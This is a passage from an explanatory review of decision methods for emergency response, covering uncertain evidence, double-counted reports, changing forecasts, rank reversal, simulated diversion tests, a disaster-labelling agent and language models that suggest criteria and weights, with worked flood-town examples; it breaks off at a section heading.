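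Yin, Nazeer and colleagues (2025), in *A robust intuitionistic fuzzy framework for optimizing emergency response strategies*, used a version of fuzzy ratings that records separately how far a rating fits and how far it doesn't, which allows for hesitation. They rated 27 strategies on response time, feasibility and acceptability to the community, and satellite communication ranked first. Fuzzy ratings seem reasonable for acceptability, which has no natural unit. Response time is measured in minutes, so a probability distribution would describe it better.

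Evidential reasoning, which often builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, allows a source to leave part of the belief unassigned. Suppose a classifier labels a bridge passable, and analysts trust it 70%. They assign 0.7 to "passable" and the other 0.3 to "don't know", rather than to "impassable". A driver whom they trust 60% reports that the bridge is impassable, so they assign 0.6 to "impassable" and 0.4 to "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies each of the classifier's assignments by each of the driver's. It discards the product for "passable" and "impassable", $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, because the two contradict each other, and scales up the remaining products so that they sum to 1. The result is 0.48 for "passable", 0.31 for "impassable" and 0.21 for "don't know".

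The main advantage is being able to record "don't know". But the town's formula needs one probability for the bridge, so somebody must still decide how to split the 0.21. Discarding contradictions is also a big step when they make up 42% of the total. A method for choosing warning technology in Sichuan tries to deal with this by measuring how far apart conflicting evaluations are, according to a summary on PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk.

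According to Zhang, earlier methods for early warning each accepted only one kind of input, although real emergencies supply several at once. Converting everything to one format loses information, as Li, Sun and Fei also point out. They also criticize the main alternative, which leaves inputs in their own formats and compares them by distance, because equal distances can have different meanings. For example, a rise in body temperature from 36.5°C to 37.5°C covers the same distance as a rise from 35.5°C to 36.5°C, but only the first suggests an infection. A value function solves this problem because someone has to decide what each step is worth.

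It also helps to keep different kinds of input separate. In *A Large Group Emergency Decision Making Method Considering Scenarios*, experts give each option an interval rating under each scenario, and the method calculates the scenario probabilities separately. This avoids mixing uncertainty about whether the flood will come with uncertainty about what staging would achieve.

How to handle missing cells depends on what is missing. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses tables in which each expert compares options in pairs. A score of 0.5 means indifference, and higher scores mean a stronger preference for the first option. Experts under time pressure leave gaps, which the method fills by assuming consistency. If an expert prefers A to B at 0.7 and B to C at 0.6, then the score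 for A over C should be $0.7 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.8$. This is a sensible way to fill in missing preferences, but it can't supply missing facts, such as whether a bridge that nobody has looked at is still standing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Sources also differ in reliability, and an overall accuracy score is a poor guide to how much weight each should get. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared a machine-learning weather model with a classical one and found that which model was better could change even between similar decisions.

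A likelihood ratio is more useful. It states how many times likelier a report is when a flood is coming than when it isn't, and it multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times LR$$

Suppose the probability of a flood is 0.2, which means odds of 0.25. A report then arrives that is three times as likely if a flood is coming as if one is not. It raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to 0.43. A second report of the same strength raises the odds to 2.25 and the probability to 0.69. The threshold for switching from staging the buses to evacuating is a probability of 0.486, so the officials stage the buses after one report and evacuate after two.

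Now suppose the first report is a classifier's label on a satellite image, and the second is a situation report whose writer copied the label. Both rest on the same image, so the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at 0.43. The correct ratio for the second report takes the first as given:

$$LR_2 = \frac{P(R_2 \mid \text{flood}, R_1)}{P(R_2 \mid \text{no flood}, R_1)}$$

For a copy, both probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. An analyst who looked at the image afresh might catch a misreading, so the ratio for her report would be a little higher. Any ratio above 1.26 would put the town past its threshold.

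Evacuating instead of staging at a probability of 0.43 wastes the equivalent of only 4,000 person-days, because the two options are nearly equal there. The harm grows with the number of copies. If ten residents repost one photograph and a system that reads their messages counts each post as independent evidence, the probability rises from 0.2 to above 0.999.

Dempster's rule has the same weakness because it also treats its sources as independent. Panels of experts have it too. Shen and colleagues observe that in emergencies experts tend to accept the opinions of people they have ties with, so three experts who agree after a phone call may provide only one independent opinion. Their method includes an easy precaution, which is to have each expert compare the options alone before any discussion.

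A forecast may include information that its users already have, without their knowing it. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) distinguishes farmers who combine a forecast with what they already know from farmers who take it at face value. The second group benefits only if the forecast is better than what they would otherwise have used, which is a reason to build existing information into it. But if the flood town's forecast already includes the latest gauge reading, an official who adjusts the forecast for that reading counts it twice. She needs to know which data went into the forecast, and up to what hour.

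### When the advice keeps changing

Suppose three successive forecasts put the probability at 0.45, 0.52 and 0.44.

| Forecast | Staging | Evacuating | Advice | Lead, in person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.850 | 0.840 | Stage | 2,500 |
| 0.52 | 0.830 | 0.840 | Evacuate | 2,400 |
| 0.44 | 0.853 | 0.840 | Stage | 3,200 |

The advice switches from staging to evacuating and back, though neither option is ever ahead by more than the equivalent of a third of a death at the town's exchange rate. The scores leave out the harm done by switching. Turning loaded buses around takes time, and residents who have been turned back once may not board again.

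A good forecast changes when new data arrive, so movement of this kind doesn't mean that the forecast is bad. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If the officials could have known that 0.52 would fall back, they should have discounted it at the time. *Jumpiness in ensemble forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone tracks* reports that the average predicted position typically shifts sideways by about 80 to 90 km between a forecast for 120 hours ahead and the update 12 hours later. The user guide of ECMWF, the European weather centre, shows a larger swing, in which forecasts for Paris on 8 December 2016 began at around 5 or 6°C and then dropped to about −2°C.

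The cyclone study found no link between a forecast's skill and its jumpiness, meaning how much it changes from run to run, so its results give no reason to trust a forecast more when several runs in a row agree. The study advises users to look at the spread of the ensemble, a set of runs from slightly different starting conditions. Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) reopen the question in *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, and say that earlier research had never shown that changes from run to run help to predict the weather.

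One remedy is a dead band, a range around the threshold in which the officials keep doing what they are doing. The cost of switching determines how wide it should be. If each change of plan costs 5,000 person-days, or 0.02 on the score, then moving from staging to evacuating pays only when

$$0.84 - 0.02 > 0.976 - 0.28p$$

that is, when $p$ exceeds 0.557. Moving back pays only when $p$ is below 0.414. With this band, the town stages the buses throughout all three forecasts.

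If the probability is rising by five points an hour, the band delays evacuation by almost an hour and a half compared with the ordinary threshold. Another common-sense rule, waiting for two forecasts in a row above the threshold, adds a delay of one forecast interval. With forecasts every six hours and only six hours' warning, that delay uses all the available time. The calculation also gives both changes of plan the same penalty, which stops being accurate once people have left. A completed evacuation can't be undone, so the upper limit deserves more care than the lower one.

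The officials can also choose to wait for a better forecast. Suppose $p$ is 0.45, and a model run due in three hours will change it to either 0.8 or 0.1, with equal chances. They stage the buses now, then evacuate if the new run gives 0.8 and keep the buses staged if it gives 0.1. If the delay makes evacuation no more dangerous, this plan scores 0.882, compared with 0.850 for staging without using the new run and 0.840 for evacuating at once. If the delay adds one death to the evacuation, the plan still scores 0.862. At 1.6 extra deaths, the new run has no value, because evacuating would be no better than keeping the buses staged, even at 0.8.

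Waiting works only while the options stay open. *HALO* (2023) applies the idea to spacecraft, with a planner that considers several landing sites at once and replans as the sensors gather more information. It worked in a simulated Martian environment. A lander's computer can calculate from its height and fuel when each site will drop out of reach, but a mayor can predict much less precisely when the road will flood.

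### Scales that move with the table

Updating the table every few minutes can itself introduce a fault. Many methods rescale each criterion so that the best option currently in the table scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose the forecast has dropped to $p = 0.02$. Staging now means 0.08 expected deaths and 6,600 person-days, while staying means 0.4 expected deaths and 1,000 person-days.

| Option | Score on fixed scales | Score after rescaling |
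|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 0.840 | 0 |
| Stage buses, decide later | 0.970 | 0.961 |
| Stay in place | 0.980 | 0.722 |

On the fixed scales, staying scores higher. Staging would avert 0.32 deaths but add 5,600 person-days, which is 17,500 for each death averted and above the officials' limit of 10,000. After rescaling, staging scores much higher than staying. The death scale now runs from 0.08 to 1 instead of from 0 to 20, but deaths still have a weight of 0.8, so one death now counts as much as about 126,000 person-days instead of 10,000. Nobody chose the new figure, and anyone who checked the weights would find them unchanged.

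The fault is easier to see if we add a fourth row for an option no one would pick, one certain to bring 20 deaths and 50,000 person-days. This stretches both scales almost back to their original length, and staying returns to first place by 0.987 to 0.977.

This effect is called rank reversal. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, traces the reversals in a supplier-selection example to the same rescaling step. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), systematic study of the problem began with Belton and Gear, who showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the others in the analytic hierarchy process. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) claims that some type of reversal occurs in virtually every method. But adding or removing an option can't reorder the others under the additive formula with fixed scales,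 because each option's score depends only on its own row.

*Closing a 17-Year Gap* measured how common the problem is by applying three tests to 27 combinations of method and data from the published literature. The first test slightly worsened each losing option, and the winner stayed on top in 96.3% of cases. The second checked pairwise comparisons for cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and 14.8% of cases failed. The third rebuilt the full ranking from the pairs and compared it with the original, and 48.1% failed. The first result is reassuring if the officials only want to know the winner. But that test would miss a reversal that needs a bigger change, like the one with the absurd option, because the worsened options stayed close to their old positions. The lower places also matter in an emergency, because the winner may stop being available.

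Some researchers don't regard reversals as faults. Saaty and Vargas replied to Belton and Gear that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. Figueira and Roy argue that there is no "true" ranking to uncover, so we should expect some instability when the data give only an order. These arguments are reasonable for a committee that is still working out what it wants, but they don't apply to the flood town, where the officials had already stated an exchange rate and the software changed it.

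### Old figures and expired options

Updates rarely reach every cell of the decision matrix at once. When the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.6, evacuation should rank above staging, but if the staging row isn't updated, staging keeps its old score and stays first.

Some methods combine old and new ratings by design. *Collaborative Dynamic Decision Making*, by Campanella, Pereira and colleagues, describes a framework that keeps a memory of past options. A new option gets its current rating, an option with both a current rating and a history gets a combination of the two, and an option that appears only in the memory keeps its previous rating. The framework is meant for choosing suppliers, where last month's rating is a fair guess at this month's. In a flood, the rule for options that appear only in the memory would keep evacuation in the ranking after the road had closed, unless the rule for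 clearing the memory removed it.

Li, Sun and Fei say that no dynamic study accounts for the way the reliability of information fades as it ages, and they point out that different types may fade at different rates. A probability can represent this fading directly. If a classifier gave a 95% probability six hours ago that a bridge was passable, and a passable bridge in a rising river has a 10% chance of failing in any hour, the probability that it is passable now is $0.95 \times 0.9^6$, or about 0.50. A year-old count of the town's residents would lose almost no reliability in those six hours.

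Options also need an expiry time. If clearing the town takes three hours and the road will flood at ten, the option to evacuate expires at seven. The performance table should show this time, because any dead band or plan to wait has to end before it.

### Weights for different phases

Many researchers think the weights should change as an emergency moves from rescue to recovery. They might change for two distinct reasons.

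Sometimes the weights must change only because a scale has changed. Suppose the town has moved everyone except the people on a few streets, so the worst case is now 2 deaths instead of 20, and the officials shorten the death scale to match. To keep one death equal to 10,000 person-days, they must lower the weight on deaths from 0.8 to 0.29. The town's values are the same, though a reporter who saw both weights might conclude that it had stopped caring about lives.

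At other times, people do change what they are willing to trade. One night in a sports hall is tolerable, but the twentieth may be much worse. Officials can agree in advance on separate exchange rates for each phase and on the event that starts the next phase, such as the last rescue. *How can a decision maker take into account the evolution of his preferences over time?* (2024) proposes changing the weights gradually, so that the decision can also change gradually. This avoids a sudden reversal between phases but makes it harder to tell which exchange rate applied at a given hour.

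*A General Multicriteria Optimization Perspective on Resilience* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that trade-offs can always be agreed in advance. The study modelled networks hit by disruptions and treated resistance, loss and rebound as separate criteria. These conflicted, most seriously over timing, and the study concludes that people generally can't state preferences among them independently of the specific case. If that holds for floods, the mayor will sometimes have to revise the agreed exchange rate between criteria during the flood, openly and in her own name.

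Li, Sun and Fei instead suggest that generative AI could adjust the criteria and weights automatically as a typhoon approaches. Software can do the arithmetic of rescaling the weights to keep an agreed exchange rate, but people were supposed to choose any new rate.

### What dynamic methods do

Li, Sun and Fei describe the usual procedure in dynamic multi-criteria methods. Experts rate the options at several times, set weights for the criteria at each time, set further weights for the times themselves, and combine everything into one ranking. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) defines this formally. Without the fuzzy numbers, the weighted-average version is

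$$V(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k \sum_i w_{i,k}\, v_{i,k}(x)$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the weight of time $k$, and the other terms are the weights and values at that time.

Averaging over time is reasonable for a supplier, whose past deliveries are evidence about the next one, but it is a mistake for cells that come from a forecast, because each new forecast replaces the last. Suppose the flood probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.6. Staging scores 0.883 and beats evacuation when the three times are averaged equally, but at the current probability it scores 0.808 and loses.

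When criteria change over time, simulating how options will perform makes more sense than averaging past data. In *Using Simulation to Incorporate Dynamic Criteria into Multiple Criteria Decision Making*, Aickelin, Reps and colleagues (2020) did this and put the simulation results into the analysis. Their top option differed from the one chosen using other decision aids. The treatment of time can therefore affect the choice, though this result doesn't show which option was better.

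The review's other main criticism is that researchers address one difficulty at a time. Methods for mixed inputs usually assume a static situation, while methods for changing situations usually assume one kind of input. Most of both assume that the criteria don't interact. Methods that do handle interaction often use the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each one. Edalatpanah notes that $n$ criteria require up to $2^n - 2$ weights. Ten criteria could require 1,022, far more than anyone could state in an emergency.

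### One method, applied to an earthquake

*Post-Natural Disasters Emergency Response Scheme Selection* (2024) is a good example of a dynamic method made for emergencies. Its case is the magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Jishishan County, China, in December 2023. Six experts, including a firefighter and a field commander, assessed six broad response plans on ten criteria. The method works as follows:

1. The experts pick the most and least important criteria and compare each with the rest. They may hesitate between answers, for instance by giving 0.6 a probability of 60% and 0.5 a probability of 40%. An optimisation program turns the comparisons into weights.
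2. A statistical step adjusts the weights. A criterion gains weight if the plans' scores on it differ from the pattern on other criteria, and loses weight if they repeat that pattern. One criterion went from 0.23 to 0.35.
3. At each time step, the method changes the weights again according to how well things are going on each criterion. The same criterion had a weight of 0.19 at the start and 0.01 on day 50.
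4. ELECTRE-Score, an outranking method, compares each plan with ten fixed reference profiles and gives it a range of scores. The plan with the highest midpoint wins, and the method returns to step 3 for the next day.

The fixed profiles in step 4 protect well against the rescaling fault. Step 2 is harder to defend because the correlations depend on which six plans are in the table, so a new plan could change the criteria weights. Step 3 is stranger still, because its stated principle is that a criterion should lose weight when performance on it falls short and gain weight when performance is outstanding, which means rescue would count for less if it were going badly.

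On the first day, search and rescue backed by supplies and shelter ranked first, with a range of 45 to 85 and a midpoint of 65. Medical care backed by reconstruction ranked second, with a range of 20 to 95 and a midpoint of 57.5. An analyst who used a point more than about 71% of the way up each range, instead of the midpoint, would have ranked medical care backed by reconstruction above search and rescue.

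The method has been tested only on an illustrative case. The researchers varied two parameters, compared the rankings with those of other methods, and reran the first 72 hours with three invented events: a building collapse at hour 12, a rainstorm at hour 32 and an aftershock at hour 50. They left live data to future research and did not estimate whether following the advice would have saved more people. Such evidence is common in the field. *A dynamic multi-attribute group emergency decision making method considering experts' hesitation* (Wang, Rodríguez and Wang, 2018) relies on one case study and comparisons with other methods. Shen and colleagues used a numerical example, and Campanella and colleagues used an invented market of four suppliers and three businesses.

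## Computer tests: simulated emergencies and language models

Researchers can't stage a thousand floods or engine fires to find out which advice works best, but they can simulate them on a computer. They must then decide what counts as the right answer in each simulated emergency, and what the results mean depends heavily on that choice.

### Choosing where to land

When an airliner has to divert, the crew must weigh weather, runways, fuel and distance within minutes. Djartov first tried to learn from pilots how to make this choice. In a 2022 online survey, 46 pilots ranked three airports in each of twelve deliberately hard scenarios. They often disagreed, and in some scenarios the two most popular airports were nearly tied. He then recombined the airports into 988 more scenarios, labelled these by their similarity to the original twelve, and trained a model on all 1,000. The model matched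 the labels just under 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Djartov therefore replaced the pilots' answers with a formula. His program places an Airbus A321 at a point on a real European flight plan and lists the five nearest airports with a long enough runway as options. Wind data come from NASA's historical records. The program adds one of 60 combinations of weather and trouble on board, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger. It then simulates the flight to each airport in ten-second steps to calculate how much fuel the aircraft would burn and how much runway it would need.

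Each airport gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

$$\text{score} = C + \lambda + D$$

$C$ measures how far conditions fall short of comfortable ones, $\lambda$ is the number of hard limits not met at the airport, and $D$ measures distance, for example from the aircraft and from the original destination. The formula rescales $C$ and $D$ so that each runs from 0 for the best airport to 1 for the worst. Most safety factors have a soft and a hard threshold. A crosswind below 10 knots adds nothing to $C$, each knot above 10 increases $C$, and a crosswind above 38 knots also adds a full point to the score through $\lambda$. For fuel left on arrival, the soft threshold is 1,500 kg and the hard threshold is 300 kg.

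Djartov works through an example with three airports:

| Airport | $C$ | $\lambda$ | $D$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle distance, mediocre weather | 0.207 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.985 |
| Farthest, good weather | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Nearest, dangerous weather | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5.000 |

The middle airport scores 0.015 higher than the farthest, although it misses four soft thresholds and the farthest misses none. Djartov defends this ranking by arguing that landing is still safe between the soft and hard thresholds, so convenience can count equally there. This is a value judgement that a cautious airline might disagree with.

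The narrow win also depends on the rescaling fault described in the previous section. Suppose visibility at the nearest airport improved from 600 to 780 metres. That is still below the hard limit of 800, so no one should land there. But the middle airport's score would rise to 1.002, and the farthest airport would rank first.

An airport that breaks a hard limit can also outrank one that breaks none, although Djartov writes that the structure prevents this. An airport loses one point for breaking a limit but can lose up to two for poor conditions and distance combined. For example, an airport with an 11-knot tailwind, above the limit of 10, can outrank a more distant airport that breaks no limit but misses several soft thresholds. Rejecting every airport that breaks a hard limit before calculating any scores would solve this, provided at least one airport remained.

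Djartov set the thresholds himself, taking the place of the expert panel. He consulted flight manuals, pilots and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center.

### Learning to copy the formula

Weather reports are never exact, so Djartov built errors into the test. The models were given the reported conditions, but he calculated the correct answer from altered wind, visibility and cloud. He made four sets of 250,000 scenarios, one with no errors and the others with light, medium or hard errors. He considers the medium set the most realistic. Its errors range from 2–10% in calm weather to 20–30% in severe weather, and they changed the best airport in 41% of scenarios.

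The models included a weighted sum, a small neural network and XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many decision trees. This table shows how often some of them picked the airport that the formula ranked first under the altered conditions:

| Method | No errors | Light | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 74% | 72% | 59% | 56% |
| Neural network | 79% | 76% | 66% | 62% |
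| XGBoost with 5,000 trees | 91% | 82% | 73% | 68% |
| The formula, using reported conditions | 100% | 86% | 59% | 55% |

The last row follows from Djartov's count of how often the errors changed the answer. With no errors or light ones, calculating the formula works better than any trained model. With medium or hard errors, XGBoost does better by about 14 points.

A likely reason is that the formula treats each report as exact. If an airport reports a crosswind of 36 knots, the formula adds no point for breaking the 38-knot limit, although a small error in the report could hide a real violation. A model trained on many such cases can learn to avoid airports where conditions are close to a limit.

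A computer could also provide this protection by applying the formula to a hundred altered versions of the report and averaging the results. Djartov trains a model instead, arguing that the simulations take too long in an emergency because each change in the wind requires new fuel and runway calculations. But his models also take fuel and runway needs as inputs, so the simulation still has to run at least once for each airport, and training a model saves only the repeat runs. It is unclear how much this helps, because Djartov compares his models with random choice rather than with a few dozen quick reruns of the formula. It would not help in the flood town, where updating the scores takes only a few multiplications.

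XGBoost's advantage may also depend on the invented errors. In the medium set, errors in severe weather are always at least 20%, a pattern the model can learn, whereas errors in real weather reports are sometimes much smaller.

Djartov prefers a second version of the task, in which the models rank all five airports. He judges the top choice with NDCG@1, which gives 1 for picking the best airport, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. Random choice averages 0.5. On the medium set, the neural network scores 0.89, XGBoost 0.84 and the weighted sum 0.72. Djartov's figures imply that the formula, applied to the reported conditions, would also score 0.84. So when the errors make the formula miss the best airport, it usually still picks a fairly high-ranking one, and the benefit of training a model looks smaller than in the first table.

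This measure uses only the airports' ranks and ignores how much better one airport is than another. The second-best airport scores 0.75 whether it is a hundredth of a point behind the best or breaks four hard limits. A crew would probably rather know how often the top recommendation was unsafe.

The same measure makes the results for larger option sets hard to interpret. The neural network's score rises from 0.89 with five airports to 0.95 with ten and 0.96 with fifteen, but picking the second-best airport earns 0.75 with five airports and 0.93 with fifteen. The network's average choice actually slips from about 0.4 places below the best with five airports to about 0.6 with fifteen, which is still a good result with three times as many options, but not an improvement.

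Djartov measures robustness by dividing a model's average performance with errors by its performance without them. In the first version of the task, the large XGBoost model has the lowest robustness of the five models he compares, at 0.82, and the neural network has the highest, at 0.86. Yet XGBoost is more accurate than the network at every error level. Its ratio is low because its accuracy without errors is high, at 91%, so the accuracy figures are a better basis for choosing between the two.

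The weights in a trained model can also mislead an official who reads them as priorities. The weighted sum trained to rank airports had its largest weights on the aircraft's altitude and the airline. Both are the same for every airport in a scenario, so they add the same amount to every score and can't affect the ranking.

Even perfect agreement with the labels would show only that a model had copied the formula, including its faults, not that the formula picks good airports. Testing that would require comparing the formula's choices with the considered judgement of several pilots, or with how real diversions turned out. The formula is also much easier to change than a trained model. If an airline lowered its crosswind limit from 38 knots to 33, the formula could use the new limit immediately, while the model would need new labels and new training. When there is time to calculate the formula,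 it seems better to use it directly and rerun it to allow for errors.

### Labels in place of decisions

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that assesses a disaster in five steps without human help. The system first decides whether a tweet and its photo contain useful information about a disaster. It then decides whether they show affected people, damaged infrastructure, rescue work or something else. In the last three steps, it judges how bad the damage is in a photo from the ground, a satellite image and a drone image.

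At each step, a classifier gives a confidence score for every possible label. A second program, the decision agent, uses these scores to choose a label or request more data. The agent learned by trial and error. It gained 1 point for a correct label, lost 5 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for requesting data.

"Correct" here means matching the label in the dataset. The system performs classification, which in the flood town would help to fill in the performance table. No step involves choosing between actions, such as sending a boat or a helicopter, or trading off criteria. The scoring treats all wrong labels as equally bad, whether the agent overlooks a destroyed building or reports damage to an intact one.

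To simplify the task, Dcruz and colleagues merged some damage categories, but they did so inconsistently. A building with minor damage counts as "major damage" in a satellite image but as "no damage" in a drone image. They also blacked out everything except the buildings in the drone images, using annotations that nobody would have during a real disaster.

A single scenario can also mix different disasters, such as a flood in Sri Lanka and a hurricane in Florida, because the program draws each tweet and image at random. When the agent requests more data, it gets a different random case instead of more data on the same one. By the end of training, it had stopped making such requests.

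Dcruz and colleagues compared the agent with 61 people who had experience of disasters: 30 volunteers, 19 victims and 12 people who worked in rescue or relief. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and 52 were Indian. After a short tutorial, the participants labelled the same kinds of tweets and images without seeing the classifiers' scores. They were right 63.34% of the time, compared with 88% for the agent.

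The reported "38.93% higher accuracy" is the ratio of these two figures. The difference is about 25 percentage points, most of which has little to do with the decision agent. Simply taking the label with the highest confidence score gives 82% accuracy, which accounts for 19 of the 25 points. The classifiers had trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules, including the odd rule about minor damage, and knowing how to run a rescue is unlikely to help anyone guess those rules.

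The decision agent adds the other 6 points. It receives only the confidence scores and the current step, so this gain must come from reinterpreting the scores, for example by accepting "destroyed" at a lower confidence. Calibrated classifiers would make this kind of correction unnecessary.

The other headline figure, 60.94% greater stability, seems to come from comparing two different things. It is the fall in the standard deviation of accuracy, from 0.3841 for the classifiers alone to 0.15 for the agent. For single answers that are either right or wrong, the standard deviation depends only on the accuracy $a$:

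$$\sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

At 82.01% accuracy this gives 0.3841, the exact figure reported for the classifiers. At 88% it gives 0.325, but the figure reported for the agent is 0.15. If the five answers in each scenario are averaged first and errors are independent, the standard deviation at 88% drops to 0.145, close to the agent's figure. Dcruz and colleagues seem to have used single answers for the classifiers and averages for the agent. Using the same method for both would show a fall of about 15%, entirely because of the higher accuracy.

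They also report that the agent got every step right in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, or 96%. That can't be true if its average score was 1.4 out of 5, as they report, because the other 73 scenarios would have to average about −84, and an agent that gets all five labels wrong loses only 25 points. If the agent is right 88% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it would get all five steps right in about 53% of scenarios, which is much less reassuring for a system meant to run without human help.

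### When a simulation shares the method's assumptions

Simulated emergencies are useful for finding faults because they can include rare combinations of events, such as an engine failure and a fuel leak during a storm, that no airline has seen often enough to study. A single simulated case in which a method recommends an unsafe runway is enough to show that the method needs fixing.

Good average results are harder to interpret, because the simulation may contain the same errors as the method. Suppose the flood town tested its scoring formula on 10,000 simulated nights, and the simulation used the town's own estimate that staging the buses leads to 4 deaths if the flood comes. The formula would do very well in this test even if the true figure were 8. But staging would then score 0.778 at a flood probability of 0.45, well below evacuation's 0.840, and the formula would be wrong to recommend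 staging. None of the 10,000 nights would reveal this error. A stronger test would use a separate model of how people and traffic behave in a flood, preferably one built by someone else, and count the deaths and person-days under each policy.

### Asking a language model for criteria

Scoring options requires a list of criteria, and people are often bad at making one. Language models can produce one in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tested how good these lists are. They chose six decisions for which experienced analysts had already published sets of objectives, including evacuating large buildings and planning cybersecurity, and asked GPT-4o Mini to produce its own. Simon and Siebert then rated each set from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one analyst from each original paper checked the ratings.

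The individual objectives were mostly fine. They were easy to understand (a median of 6.25) and usually possible to measure and influence (5 for each). The lists as a whole were poor, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. For building evacuation, the model produced 20 objectives but left out risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original paper on that decision, said that the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create" but that nobody should use them for a serious analysis.

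The most common fault was including means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. In the flood town, a model might propose "maximise the number of people moved before the river peaks" as a third criterion. This matters mainly because it prevents deaths, which the officials already count, so including it would count some deaths twice and could change the recommendation. At a flood probability of 0.45, staging leads evacuation by 0.850 to 0.840 without the extra criterion. If the officials gave the new criterion a weight of 0.1, reduced the other weights in proportion, and scored evacuation at 1 and staging at 0.5 on it, evacuation would lead by 0.856 to 0.815.

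Rewording the request made little difference. Simon and Siebert wrote a longer prompt that explained all nine properties and told the model to leave out means objectives. It improved 15 of the 54 ratings and lowered 6, and the model mostly did not follow the instruction about means objectives. Combining step-by-step guidance with an expert's criticism of the first attempt helped more. For the cybersecurity decision, this raised the rating for avoiding redundancy from 2 to 5, but the rating for completeness only from 3 to 4. A mayor without a decision analyst at hand couldn't easily supply that criticism.

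Three other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, gave broadly similar results on some of the decisions, although Gemini's lists were shorter. All four models are well behind those available in late 2026, so the exact ratings are probably out of date. The results may also depend on how much has been published about a decision. The model's most complete list was for energy decisions in a defence department, where the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that the model may have seen in training. The model might be less helpful to a town with unusual local risks.

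Simon and Siebert recommend that people list their own objectives first, so that the model's suggestions don't narrow their thinking. They then merge the two lists, use the model to improve the wording of individual objectives, and have an analyst remove overlaps before everyone reviews the result. In their demonstration, they reduced 9 human objectives and 12 from a model to a final list of 6. This takes time, so the flood town would need to do it long before the river rises.

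Used this way, a language model carries fairly little risk. Officials can reject a bad suggestion, and a good one may remind them of something they had forgotten, such as the safety of the bus drivers. The main danger is that a long, fluent list looks complete when it isn't. Officials must also still decide how much each accepted criterion should count. Simon says that "deciding what truly matters remains a human task" in *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026), an article about the study from MCI, Siebert's university.

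### Asking a language model for scores and weights

Filling in the performance table suits AI better than setting weights does, because the table should contain facts. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe AISHA, a system that uses language models to forecast short-term risks in humanitarian crises. It searches many sources, produces competing interpretations and attaches a confidence level to each, while human analysts check the work at critical stages. They report that pilots in real crises reduced the analysts' mental load and made their judgements easier to trace, but they give no figures for either benefit. The most important test for use in a performance table would be whether the confidence levels are calibrated.

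Officials should ask a language model, as they would a human expert, for a range of person-days rather than a rating out of 10. They can then compare the answer with past evacuations and apply their own value function.

Weights are harder to justify. *A Literature Review on the Integration of AI with AHP/ANP* (Wei and Rokou, 2024) describes using AI to turn surveys, reports and expert opinions into weights, or into pairwise comparisons for the analytic hierarchy process. Wei and Rokou suggest that this could save work and reduce bias, but warn that language models can have their own biases and may misread ambiguous or specialised language. Their short review presents no test of whether the resulting weights match those people would have chosen themselves.

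A small difference in interpretation can change the decision. Suppose the mayor has said in a meeting, "Lives come first, but we can't empty the town every time it rains." A language model has to turn this into a number on the nine-point scale, comparing the prevention of 20 deaths with the prevention of 50,000 person-days of disruption. Both 5 and 6 seem reasonable. A 5 makes each death count as 12,500 person-days, and a 6 as 15,000. At a flood probability of 0.45, evacuating instead of staging the buses adds 13,125 person-days of disruption for each death averted. The town would therefore stage the buses with a rating of 5 and evacuate with a rating of 6.

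Asking the model several times, or in different words, would show whether its answer was stable. But a model that answered 6 every time could still be wrong about the mayor. The consistency check in the analytic hierarchy process wouldn't help either, because two criteria require only one comparison, so no inconsistency is possible. Even with more criteria, a set of weights can be perfectly consistent without reflecting anyone's views.

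A language model could still help by finding relevant statements in old meeting records and showing officials what different weights would imply. It could prompt the mayor to say whether she would accept 13,125 person-days of disruption to prevent one death. Her answer would determine the choice at that flood probability, and she could give it without knowing anything about weights.

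## Experiments with people deciding under time pressure

Even with a good forecast and agreed weights, the mayor may have only minutes to use them. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how people use AI advice, but few set deadlines, and fewer still involved professionals.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis on 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. AI help improved people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

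These comparisons need tasks with a right answer, so they apply to the flood probability but not to the weights. If the river model forecasts better than the mayor, letting her adjust its figure by intuition will probably make it worse, unless she has information the model lacks. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, which supports the proposed division of labour. However, this pattern comes from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways.

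### Deadlines and wrong advice

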